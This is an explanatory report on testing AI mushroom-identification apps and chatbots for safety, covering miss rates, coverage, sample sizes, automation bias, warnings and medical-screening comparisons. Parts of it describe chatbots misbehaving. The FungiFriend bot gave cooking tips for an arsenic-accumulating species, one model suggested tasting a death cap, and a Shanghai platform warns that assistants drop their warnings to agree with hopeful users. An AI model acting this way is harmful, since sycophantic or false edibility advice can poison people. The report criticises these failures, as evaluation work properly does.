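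General AI models now compete with the specialised apps. In 2026 the software company Quesma gave a range of them 1,040 photographs of 55 species from FungiTastic, the Danish collection, and told them to reply with only the five most likely Latin names. Quesma added newer models in a follow-up. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash put the right species first 65% of the time and somewhere in its five guesses 85% of the time. The figures were 54% and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 51% and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

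These figures don't show that the best tool in the *npj* study, at about 85%, is better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, or that apps have improved from 49% to 85% since the Australian test. Both could be true, but each test used different species and photographs, and a few more easy boletes can move an average by several points. In *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps* (2026), the British naturalist James Common makes a similar point about an earlier plant test on the same blog. He suspects that the apps scored too well in that test because most of the species were easy to recognise.

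### Harmless mistakes and deadly ones

Quesma's results also include the wrong names the models gave. The percentages below appear to combine all the models' answers in the first test.

| Species in the photograph | Right name | Wrong name, of an edible species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | 29% | 48% |
| Death cap (deadly) | 46% | 17% |
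| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39% | 23% |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16% | 27% |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 32% |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 49% |

An accuracy score doesn't reflect how harmful each error is. The models did very badly on hornbeam boletes and much better on death caps, but they usually mistook the hornbeam bolete for the brown birch bolete, and someone who eats one because of that mistake comes to no harm. The 17% error rate for death caps is far more serious. Most of those errors identified the death cap as the grisette, an edible relative, or the ochre brittlegill.

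Accuracy on deadly species alone isn't a safe guide either. The models identified the fool's funnel correctly six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they also mistook it for an edible species more often. Most of their wrong answers for the fool's funnel were edible mushrooms, such as the miller and the field mushroom. They often mistook the dapperling for other poisonous species, which would still have put a forager off.

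A forager should therefore ask for the missed danger for each deadly species, meaning the share of its specimens that the app calls safe. A single figure for all poisonous species can hide large differences between them. Quesma reports a figure of about 12% for the best models in the first test and more than a third for Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller open model. An average of 12% could mean that a model misses 12% of the specimens of every species, or that it always misses one deadly species in eight and never misses the others. The second model would be more dangerous to someone who forages where a missed species grows.

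The tester also has to decide which species count as dangerous. Quesma took its edible species from Poland's official list of mushrooms approved for sale and its deadly ones from a list on Wikipedia. The yellow knight was on both lists. Some countries consider it edible, although it has killed people. A developer could improve an app's safety score just by counting it as edible.

It is also unclear when a chatbot's answer counts as calling a mushroom safe. For the follow-up, Quesma sent the models photographs with the question "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer freely. For one poisonous mushroom, all eight answers on the page suggested an edible species, usually shiitake, but seven also warned the user not to eat it based on the photograph. The models therefore missed the danger eight times if only the names count, but once if the warnings count too. The author chose these examples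 by hand, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate by either measure. A proper test would report both, because some users will read the name and skip the warning.

A test that scores only the mushroom's name and the presence of a warning can miss other dangerous advice. One answer misidentified a death cap in a photograph as a brittlegill and suggested tasting "a tiny nibble" and spitting it out. It ended with the usual warning not to eat anything based on a photo.

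### How often the app answers

An app that never gives an answer will never label something dangerous as safe. Quesma found that one model, Muse Spark 1.2, looked safe only because it so often declined to guess. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management of Snakebite Envenoming*, a review of snakebite apps, reports that an app called AI.Nature returned no result for any of the 24 photographs the reviewers gave it.

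Another app, Snake ID, named 2 of the 24 snakes correctly (8%), but that figure doesn't reflect how dangerous its errors were. It gave the wrong venomous species for 7, found no snake in 5 and called 10 nonvenomous. Naming the wrong venomous species could lead a doctor to the wrong antivenom, but the patient would still go to hospital. Calling a venomous snake nonvenomous could persuade someone it had bitten to stay at home. The reviewers also found an app that reported more than 100% accuracy for each identification.

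Results therefore need to state coverage, the share of cases in which the app gives an answer. The Alberta test did something close to this. Flora Incognita, one of the two plant apps in the test, makes no suggestion when its best score is below 0.2, so the researchers excluded 209 such images when calculating its accuracy. This reflects what a user sees, but the accuracy then applies only to plants the app named. Comparing it with an app that names everything would be unfair unless the reader knows how many images each app gave an answer for.

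The rate of missed danger also depends on coverage, the share of photographs for which the app gives an answer. Suppose an app is shown 100 death caps and gives no answer for 60, calls 30 dangerous and calls 10 edible. It has missed 10% of all the death caps, but 25% of the 40 for which it gave an answer. The 10% is the better measure of harm if users throw away every mushroom the app doesn't identify. If they keep taking photographs until they get an answer, the rate is closer to 25%. The developer should publish both figures, along with the share of edible mushrooms that the app calls edible, since an app that called every mushroom dangerous would otherwise get a perfect score.

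### A perfect score on 100 death caps

Dimitrova and colleagues write that mushroom apps are still not accurate enough for safe use in the real world. What result would show that an app is safe enough?

If an app misses a share *m* of all death caps, the chance that it recognises *n* unrelated specimens in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. An app with a 3% miss rate would recognise 100 in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A perfect score on 100 specimens is therefore only just enough to rule out a miss rate of 3% with the usual 95% confidence.

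The general limit is the value of *m* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. The table uses the exact formula.

| Specimens tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate the result allows |
| --- | --- |
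| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Common tested six apps on ten familiar British fungi, and Quesma used up to 20 photographs of each species. A few misses in tests like these are enough to show that an app is bad, but the tests are much too small to show that an app is good. A single miss also increases the number of specimens needed. With one miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes some 4,700 specimens, instead of 3,000 with no misses.

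The 3% is an upper limit, so an app with no misses in 100 specimens may well have a true miss rate far below it. Its developer may have good reasons to think so, but the test hasn't shown it. Suppose users submit a million photographs each autumn and 1 in 200 shows a deadly species. A miss rate of 3% would mean 150 deadly mushrooms called safe, while a rate of 0.1% would mean 5. A developer who has tested only 100 specimens can't tell which of these rates is closer to the app's true rate.

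A perfect score is even less convincing when many apps are compared. If 12 apps all had a true miss rate of 3% and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 44% chance that at least one got all 100 specimens right. A magazine might then name that app the safest when it had only been lucky, so the winner needs a second test on new specimens.

Pooling the deadly species makes it easier to reach 3,000, but the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. If 15 of the 3,000 specimens were fatal dapperlings, an app with a perfect score could still miss up to 18% of fatal dapperlings. Nobody will ever collect enough specimens of the rarest species, so the developer has to handle those with a rule, such as sending every lookalike to an expert, instead of relying on a test score.

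Nobody has tested pharmacists or mycologists on 3,000 death caps either, as developers could fairly complain. It still makes sense to demand more evidence from an app, because it repeats a mistake for every user who photographs a similar mushroom until somebody notices, whereas an expert who looks at a few hundred baskets in a season has few chances to repeat one. The complaint does support a different kind of test, in which apps and experts identify the same specimens. If an app missed fewer than the local pharmacist did, that would be worth knowing even if the test couldn't establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for either.

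### Ten photographs of one death cap

Photographing 100 death caps ten times each is the quickest way to get 1,000 test photographs, but it gives weaker evidence than photographing 1,000 specimens. The calculation above multiplies chances together, which only works if the results are independent. Ten photographs of one mushroom share its age and colour, the light, and the leaves covering its base, so if the app recognises the first, it will probably recognise the other nine.

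A common approximation shows how much this matters. With *k* photographs of each specimen, and a correlation of *r* between the results for photographs of the same specimen, the useful number of tests is

total photographs / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With 1,000 photographs, ten per specimen and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 2.5%, whereas counting every photograph as independent would give 0.3%. Flipping or darkening the photographs adds even less information, since it adds no new mushrooms.

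Specimens can also be related. Death caps in one clump usually grow from the same underground fungus, in the same soil and weather, and one person probably photographed them all with the same phone. A careful test would count the clump as one find and include finds from different woods, regions and years. A test on 3,000 death caps from a single Danish autumn could miss a problem that appears only in a dry year or in California.

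Repeated photographs of the same mushroom can still show whether an app is right every time or only most of the time. Suppose an app recognises death caps in 95% of photographs. It might misidentify 5% of death caps from every angle, or it might misidentify every death cap in one photograph out of twenty. In the second case, if the errors are unrelated, a user who takes three separate pictures has a 14% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and may well believe it if they hope the mushroom is edible.

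Chatbots can also give different answers to the same photograph, because they choose their words partly at random. A tester who asks once and gets "death cap" has shown only that the model can recognise the mushroom. The tester should ask several times, with different wording and photographs from different angles, and count the specimen as a miss if any answer calls it edible. The 3/*n* limit still depends on the number of specimens, but the model faces a much harder test on each one.

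### Why laboratory scores are so high

Academic papers on mushroom classifiers often report far higher accuracy than any of the apps achieve. *Combination Ensemble and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for High-Accuracy Classification of Wild Edible Macrofungi* reports 97.36% for a combination of three networks. *Deep Ensemble Learning and Explainable AI for Multi-Class Classification of Earthstar Fungal Species* reports over 96% for its best models. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI for Fine-Grained Macrofungi Classification*, which covers inky caps, reports 89.35% for the best single network and 72.05% for the weakest.

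These scores are high partly because the models had few names to choose from. The earthstar models chose among eight species and the inky cap models among seven, so a random guess would be right 12% to 14% of the time. FungiTastic has 2,829 species, so the 75% that its best network scored is arguably more impressive.

These tests also leave out species the classifier wasn't trained on. If a classifier is 97% accurate on the species it was trained on, but those make up only 60% of what users photograph, it can name at most about 58% of their mushrooms correctly.

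Some of these tests can't detect a missed danger. *Explainable deep learning ensemble framework for accurate classification* (2026) used 3,600 images of 18 poisonous species. If every available label is a poisonous species, the program can't label a death cap edible, however badly it performs. A test on edible species alone can't detect a missed danger either, because it includes no dangerous mushrooms. Both kinds of test can measure how well a network separates similar mushrooms, which is the usual purpose of such papers, but neither supports a claim about food safety.

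A test can also overstate a network's accuracy if photographs of the same find appear in both the training and test sets. If researchers have four pictures of each find and set aside a random fifth of all the pictures for testing, more than 99% of the test pictures will have at least one companion from the same find in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising the log, the moss or the lighting. Dividing the data by find prevents this, and dividing it by year, as FungiTastic does, is better still. A reader who sees a score of 97% should first check how the data was divided.

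*Phenotypic Analysis of Edible Mushroom Fruiting Bodies in Monocular RGB Images*, a critical review, explains that earlier studies on telling edible from poisonous mushrooms mostly used tables of described features rather than photographs. Someone had already examined each mushroom and recorded the relevant features, which is the hard part for a forager with a phone. The review warns that results from these tables are not equivalent to recognising an image, because a table leaves out differences in background, pose and picture quality, as well as anything that hides part of the mushroom.

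### Testing on the photographs people take

Foragers photograph mushrooms in poor light, half covered by leaves or on the kitchen table. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* lists several conditions in which accuracy drops sharply, including undergrowth in front of the mushroom, poor light, cleaning for the kitchen and the immature button stage. A collection built by people who record fungi as a hobby probably has few pictures of washed mushrooms. Even the volunteers who use the Danish app are likely to be better photographers than someone who has just picked mushrooms to eat.

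Quesma's test has this weakness, and another that affects any test of general AI models on public pictures. The FungiTastic photographs and their labels are freely available, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make their scores too high. On the other hand, each model got only one photograph, and might have done better with three. Quesma quotes an iNaturalist guide that calls for at least that many, showing the mushroom where it grew, the cap, and the stem and gills. Telling the models that the photograph came from Denmark did not help them.

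The best test material would be a random sample of what users submit to the app. Users would have to keep the mushroom so that an expert could examine it and, if the expert was unsure, a laboratory could check its DNA. Rhein-Zeitung's *Pilze sammeln per KI* (2026) describes a small version of this, in which reporters took apps and AI tools into the woods near Neuwied, Germany, with the mushroom expert Stefan Elmer.

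Labelling errors matter more as the target gets stricter. If experts mislabel 1 specimen in 200, a test with 3,000 specimens labelled as death caps will include about 15 of other species. An app that correctly called one of these edible would appear to have missed a death cap. The tester would have to re-examine every apparent miss and some of the apparent successes, since checking only the misses would make the app look better than it is.

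A random sample of submissions would have to be impractically large to include enough deadly mushrooms. If 1 submission in 200 shows a deadly species, finding 3,000 of them would take about 600,000 submissions, each identified by an expert. Combining two tests would be more practical. In the first, mycologists would find deadly specimens over several seasons and have ordinary people photograph them with their own phones, to measure how often the app fails to flag each species as dangerous. The second would use a few thousand random submissions to measure false alarms, coverage, the base rate of deadly species and how often people photograph species the app wasn't trained to recognize.

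The developer also has to keep the test specimens away from anyone who trains the app. If the team checks each new version on the same 3,000 death caps and keeps the best one, the app will gradually fit those particular mushrooms, and a perfect score on them will be weak evidence of how it handles others. Each update also needs its own test before people use it to decide what to eat, because a new network can be more accurate on average and still miss a species that the old one always caught.

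## What the user is shown and how people act on it

An app reduces a classifier's long list of scores to a few words and pictures. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions that seemed to come from an AI. In a mushroom-picking game, players made better choices when the app showed reasons for its answer, and photographs of similar mushrooms helped most. Many apps and chatbots rely instead on a written warning not to eat anything based on a photo. There is very little evidence on whether such warnings change what people do.

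### One set of scores, four screens

The first section described a photo that scores 0.70 for the edible paddy straw mushroom and 0.25 for the death cap. The table shows what four apps with different designs would do with those scores.

| Design | What the user sees |
| --- | --- |
| One name with an edibility tag | Paddy straw mushroom. Edible. |
| Ranked list with lookalikes | Paddy straw mushroom (70%), death cap (25%), with pictures of both |
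| One name with a general warning | Paddy straw mushroom. Never eat a mushroom because an app has identified it. |
| One name and nothing on edibility | Paddy straw mushroom |

Only the ranked list includes the death cap. The other designs reduce the probabilities to a single name and don't show how uncertain it is. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes the apps on sale this way. The general warning is good advice, but the same words would appear under a chanterelle identified with 99.9% confidence, so the user can't tell from them that this mushroom is far riskier than most.

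None of these designs applies a danger threshold. An app that did would show a warning such as "This could be a death cap. Do not eat it", because 25% is far above even the lenient limit of 1%.

A ranked list shows the classifier's uncertainty better than a single name, but it leaves the user to choose. That worked well for the Danish volunteers as a group, but a beginner who wants to eat the mushroom may pick the edible species on the list.

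Real products mix these designs. Picture Mushroom, one of the apps in the 2023 Australian test, shows several similar species, and the user compares pictures to find the closest match. Its App Store page also advertises warnings about "some toxic mushrooms" and lists "toxicity ID" as a paid feature. A site for recording wildlife, such as iNaturalist, can leave out edibility because its users need only a name.

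### What the app stores promise

Picture & Photo Identifier Company advertises its *Mushroom Identifier* as 95.07% accurate on more than 5,000 species. The app's store page doesn't describe the test behind that number or warn users about eating what they find. It invites users to upload "a photo of an insect" and attributes the app's record results to a large database of insect pictures, so the figure may well have come from a different app. Even if the figure is for this app, accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

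Other listings make vaguer promises. Picture AI's *Mushroom Identification ID App* offers to identify all types of mushrooms "with high accuracy". *Mushrooms*, a photo identifier and field guide, promises warnings about poisonous species, then adds "Pick mushrooms with confidence!" A reader could reasonably conclude that a mushroom without a warning is safe to pick.

Picture Mushroom's listing describes the app as fast and accurate, and advertises a map that helps users know which mushrooms to pick and where to find them. But a customer review on the same page quotes the app's disclaimer, which rules out using its results as a basis for "EATING or TOUCHING" anything. The disclaimer is much more accurate than the advertising, since the app correctly identified fewer than half of the specimens in the Australian test.

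Developers can't easily argue that eating is an unusual use of their products. Claypool notes that the top Google Trends searches associated with "mushroom identification" are about mushrooms as food. *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* (Claypool, 2024), a magazine version of the same report, contrasts apps with experienced foragers, who generally say how sure they are and suggest how to rule out toxic lookalikes. But a cautious app may lose customers, because users may think it is broken if it gives a vague answer.

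Some companies advertise more carefully. Snappit, an app maker, tells readers of its guide *Best Mushroom Identification Apps in 2026* (2026) never to eat a wild mushroom based on an app alone, and recommends the apps for teaching children about fungi.

### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow a machine's answer even when other evidence they have contradicts it. Some of the clearest measurements come from studies of radiologists, who can check the machine's answer against the image themselves.

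For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The researchers gave them a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
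| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Those mammograms may have been harder to grade, which could explain part of the gap.

A small study published in July 2026 avoids that problem because the same people read the same cases twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers first worked alone, then used a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at these cases slightly less closely with the tool.

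The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The researchers suggest that developers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms themselves. This isn't settled, because the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch study were especially likely to follow overly alarming suggestions. If the pattern holds for foragers, users would find it harder to correct a wrong "edible" than a wrong "poisonous", which is another reason to set a strict threshold.

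Foragers may be more easily misled than radiologists. Beginners often have no opinion of their own to check the app's answer against, and they may have come to trust the app on easy cases, much as the radiologists in the Dratsch study came to trust the AI over its first ten suggestions. Someone who has seen an app name ten common mushrooms correctly has learned almost nothing about how well it identifies death caps. But a forager can always choose not to eat a mushroom, while the radiologists had to grade every picture.

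People say they would be more careful when more is at stake. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) describes interviews with users of a bird identification app. They always used the app in everyday life, partly because it took so little effort. When the interviewers asked them to imagine riskier uses, they weighed the app's ability and the danger. One user would still recommend it for a sick bird, but only with a "triple check" against scientific sources, because the bird might get the wrong treatment. But these answers are about imagined situations, and someone who has gathered mushrooms to feed their family may check less than they expect to.

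### Showing people why

If people follow wrong answers because they can't see anything wrong with them, an app could show the evidence behind each answer. An Austrian research group tested this with 410 people in an online virtual mushroom hunt (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*). Players had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, using an app that showed an AI's classification of each picture.

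The researchers split the players into four groups. The first saw an explanation of each answer, which marked the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI and included example pictures. The second received a short lesson on how the AI worked. The third got both the explanations and the lesson, and the fourth got neither.

Players with explanations made better decisions, and their trust in the AI better matched its reliability. The lesson had no detectable effect, and players' existing knowledge of mushrooms or of AI did not affect their performance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, reports that the researchers suspected the lesson had been too short. A longer course might work, but few people will take one before using a free app.

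The group then moved the game to an artificial indoor forest at an Austrian media art festival, where 328 visitors played it on tablets as they walked around. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, found that explanations again helped people judge edibility and decide what to pick. This time the explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted the app. A developer who tests a new screen only by asking users whether they trust it could therefore miss an improvement in their decisions.

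Explanations differ in how much they help. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds with 501 participants: a heat map of the parts of the photo that contributed most to the answer, a list of concepts the network had detected in the photo, and the most similar pictures from the AI's collection. The similar pictures improved decisions the most. Heat maps, though well established, seemed less useful than the researchers had expected.

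The results also varied from mushroom to mushroom. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one, which helps explain why example pictures had an advantage. A player who sees that the "matching" mushrooms have a different stem can reject the answer without knowing anything about neural networks. In a photo of a death cap, a heat map over the cap shows only that this part influenced the AI's answer. Example pictures would help much less with two species that look the same in photographs, and could make a wrong answer more convincing.

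In the experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), factory workers and radiologists did better when the AI's answers came with explanations. The factory workers' median error rate with explanations was a fifth of the rate without them.

The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch suggested displaying probabilities to reduce automation bias. But in one experiment covered by *Explain To Decide*, people switched to the AI's answer more often when they saw its confidence score. Switching helps when high confidence means the answer is probably right, but it is dangerous when the mushroom belongs to a species the classifier was not trained on, because a score of "99%" then gives the user more reason to believe a wrong name.

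Nobody could be poisoned in the mushroom game, so players may have taken more risks than they would with real food, or paid less attention. The game compares app designs under the same conditions, so it is good evidence that one design is safer than another, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would eat a death cap.

### Do warnings work?

There seems to be no published experiment in which foragers use the same app with and without a warning. Research on related problems is only partly relevant. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at ways to reduce misplaced reliance on AI advice, using school science questions and diagnosis problems. It assumes that people learn the right answer after each problem and can adjust their trust as they go, whereas a forager who trusts a wrong identification may learn of the error only after eating the mushroom.

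A warning that appears on every result doesn't help users distinguish dangerous mushrooms from safe ones. One Picture Mushroom reviewer was puzzled that every mushroom came with a notice not to touch or eat it, and wondered whether this was "just the curse of this app".

A warning on every mushroom doesn't help users tell which ones are dangerous. In the third section's hypothetical example, if an app puts a warning on all 10,000 mushrooms, only 5% of those with a warning are dangerous. If it warns only about the 665 that the classifier flags, 475 of them (71%) are dangerous. Someone who has ignored the universal warning several times and felt fine has some reason to think it means little, even though the next mushroom may be a death cap.

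Claypool argues that companies should constantly remind users that AI makes mistakes, rather than rely on a single notice in the terms of use or on first opening an app. Claypool also argues that they should test high-risk uses before release and publish the error rates. A published error rate is probably more useful than a reminder, because a user who reads "this app calls 1 in 8 poisonous mushrooms edible" can judge the risk of relying on it.

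Researchers could settle much of this with the Austrian game. They could give one group no warning, a second the same warning on every mushroom, and a third a warning only when the probability of danger was above the threshold, then count the poisonous mushrooms each group picked.

Medical disclaimers have become less common in the answers of some AI models. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, using plain prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" The study looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers to the written questions that included such a statement fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

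The reported disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit the results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very few, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave them for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin pictures. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, so disclaimers became rarer but did not disappear from every model.

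The models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. A more accurate model does need fewer disclaimers, but its users also get less practice at catching its mistakes. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may matter more to a patient than a statement that the model isn't a doctor.

### Asking a chatbot

Unlike a screen that shows only a name and a tag, a chatbot can explain why an identification is uncertain and ask questions. It can also follow the name with cooking instructions. In 2024, Meta added a chatbot called FungiFriend to a Facebook group where 13,500 people discuss and identify mushrooms. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips*, a member asked how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*. The bot called it "edible but rare" and suggested sautéing it in butter, adding it to soups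 or stews, or pickling it. People once thought this species was edible, but it accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death.

The member had typed the species name, so the bot didn't have to identify it from an image. The bot was wrong about whether the species was edible, and a perfect image classifier would not have prevented that mistake.

On a phone, the chatbot appeared as the first option in the group, ahead of the human members. Claypool told 404 Media that other people in a public group may correct bad advice, but nobody else sees a private chat. Beginners who are afraid of asking a stupid question are the most likely to ask the bot. A moderator said the group would remove the chatbot. Meta did not immediately respond to questions.

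A conversation also lets users reveal the answer they want. In July 2026, Shanghai's rumour-refuting platform warned that if users seem to believe a mushroom is safe, an assistant may play down the risk, or withdraw an earlier warning and call the mushroom edible. The platform gave no measurements, so it isn't clear how often this happens, but a case in Japan fits the warning. SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025) reports that an AI agreed with a man's own guess when he couldn't reach an expert.

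Users can also ask questions that assume the wrong answer. In the example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, the user called the mushrooms delicious and asked how to cook them. One version of the model rejected the assumption and added that cooking would not destroy the toxins. Another warned that the mushrooms looked like death caps but then gave cooking methods for safe kinds, so a hurried reader could skip the warning and find a recipe.

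In the main part of Quesma's follow-up test, nine models gave free-form answers to a neutral question about 360 photos of 19 poisonous species. They were no better at naming species than when they could give only Latin names, but they nearly always added a warning. Among more than 3,000 answers, Quesma found only one dangerous mistake with no warning and four more with weaker warnings.

The answer without a warning came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which misidentified a deadly brown roll-rim as a shiitake. Shiitake grow on wood, so the mushroom's apparent growth from soil was a clue that the name was wrong. But the answer included a fluent explanation for this, which was that shiitake sometimes sprout from buried wood.

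Quesma also recorded how often each model asked for more evidence, such as a photo of the underside or a spore print.

| Model | Named the right species | Asked for more when right | Asked for more when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
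| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

Every model made these requests more often when it was wrong, so they carry some information, unlike a warning on every answer. But the most accurate model was also the least likely to ask when it was wrong. If every answer other than the right species counts as wrong, Gemini 3.8 Flash was still wrong about one time in seven when it didn't ask for more. A user who took the lack of a request as a sign of certainty would be taking a large risk.

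It is hard to tell what the makers have changed since 2024. The answers in Quesma's test were cautious, whereas FungiFriend gave cooking tips, but the models and questions were also different. Nobody has published a test of old and new models on the same photos, with both neutral and hopeful questions. In the Shanghai platform's report, experts call for conspicuous risk notices whenever users ask about eating or medical matters.

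An app built on one of these models may also omit a warning the model would otherwise give, because the developer can ask for a name alone, as Quesma did in its first test. Quesma argues that the developer is then responsible for communicating the result safely.

### Should an app say "edible"?

An app that never calls a mushroom edible avoids the most dangerous thing it could tell a user. A photo also isn't enough to justify the word, because "edible" describes a species, not the condition of the mushrooms someone has picked. Claypool gives the example of fruit that has gone bad on a kitchen counter, which a species identifier would still treat as food. Opinions about whether a species is edible can also change, as they did for *Sarcosphaera coronaria*.

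If a classifier gives the wrong name, a user who looks it up in a good field guide will find accurate information about the wrong mushroom. Someone who sees "paddy straw mushroom" can find out in seconds that people eat it. Looking up the name might make some people stop and read about the death cap, but it might also take them to a recipe with no warning about identification.

Removing edibility information altogether would also remove useful warnings, such as those the invented classifier correctly gave for 475 of 500 dangerous mushrooms. Many of the people who need these warnings aren't foraging for food. Two of Picture Mushroom's reviewers used the app to keep dogs away from poisonous mushrooms. In the Australian state of Victoria, the poisons centre took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, and nearly half involved children under five.

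A parent whose toddler has swallowed part of a mushroom should call a poison centre immediately, even if an app identifies the rest as edible. Dimitrova and colleagues warn that false reassurance from an app can delay that call, and they recommend using apps only as learning aids.

Mushroom identification apps have plenty of defenders as learning aids. Claypool considers the best ones reliable enough to be powerful educational tools. Merriwether, who writes about foraging, argues that mushrooms are easier for apps to identify than plants, because a plant looks different as a seedling, in flower and in fruit, whereas the visible mushroom is one small, specialised part of the fungus. This is a fair point about plants, but a death cap still in its egg looks very little like a mature one, and a beginner might well pick it.

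A compromise would be to show "poisonous" but never "edible". This keeps the 475 correct warnings, but users would soon read the absence of a warning as "edible", and the 25 dangerous mushrooms that the classifier missed would look as safe as before. To prevent this, the app would have to state on every result not marked "poisonous" that it had not judged the mushroom safe, which is another blanket warning that people may learn to ignore.

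Giving users something to check is the better-supported option. When the app answers "paddy straw mushroom", it could also show the death cap, with pictures of the young stages of both, and tell the user to dig up the base and take a spore print. The Austrian experiments suggest that people decide better when they can see a reason to doubt a wrong answer. Giving users these checks would also preserve habits that foragers already have. Kaaronen's *Mycological rationality* (2020), a survey of 894 Finnish foragers, describes the precautionary rules of thumb they learn from one another. A rule such as "eat only what you can identify with certainty" protects people only if they don't treat the app's answer as certain.

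## How medical image classifiers handle a missed disease

Some clinics already use an image classifier to rule out a disease without a doctor looking at the picture. Every such system misses some cases. In the trial behind the first one that US regulators authorised, about 1 in 23 of the people it cleared had the eye disease it screened for. Doctors can accept that rate because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients come back for more tests, and a specialist examines everyone the program flags. A forager has no such backup, and false alarms do more harm in medicine, where they can lead to biopsies, anxiety and longer queues, so a mushroom app can be far more cautious than a cancer screening programme.

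### An eye test that refuses bad photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients get eye exams as often as they should. The trial tested IDx-DR, a system that checks for the disease at a patient's regular doctor's office. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

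An office staff member with four hours of training takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One program checks their focus, exposure, colour and field of view, and alerts the operator within seconds if they aren't good enough. If the operator still can't get usable images, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils. A second program runs only after the images pass this check. It checks the images for small bleeds, bulging vessels and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into a single result indicating whether the patient has more than mild disease.

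The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Expert photographers also took wider, more detailed pictures, which a specialist centre graded without using the AI's answer. Among the 819 people with both results, IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 cases and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

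The developers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance and discussed them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so they couldn't decide afterwards what counted as good enough. But the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target.

The 25 missed cases were among 581 people the system cleared, a rate of 1 in 23. The trial recruited extra people at high risk, so the rate in an ordinary clinic would probably be nearer 1 in 30. Most of the missed cases were less serious. Of 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, the system flagged 37. US guidelines recommend another examination after a year for people with mild disease or none, which could catch a missed case if the patient attends.

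Each of the 65 false alarms led to a referral. An eye specialist examines everyone the system flags, so a false alarm alone doesn't lead to unnecessary treatment.

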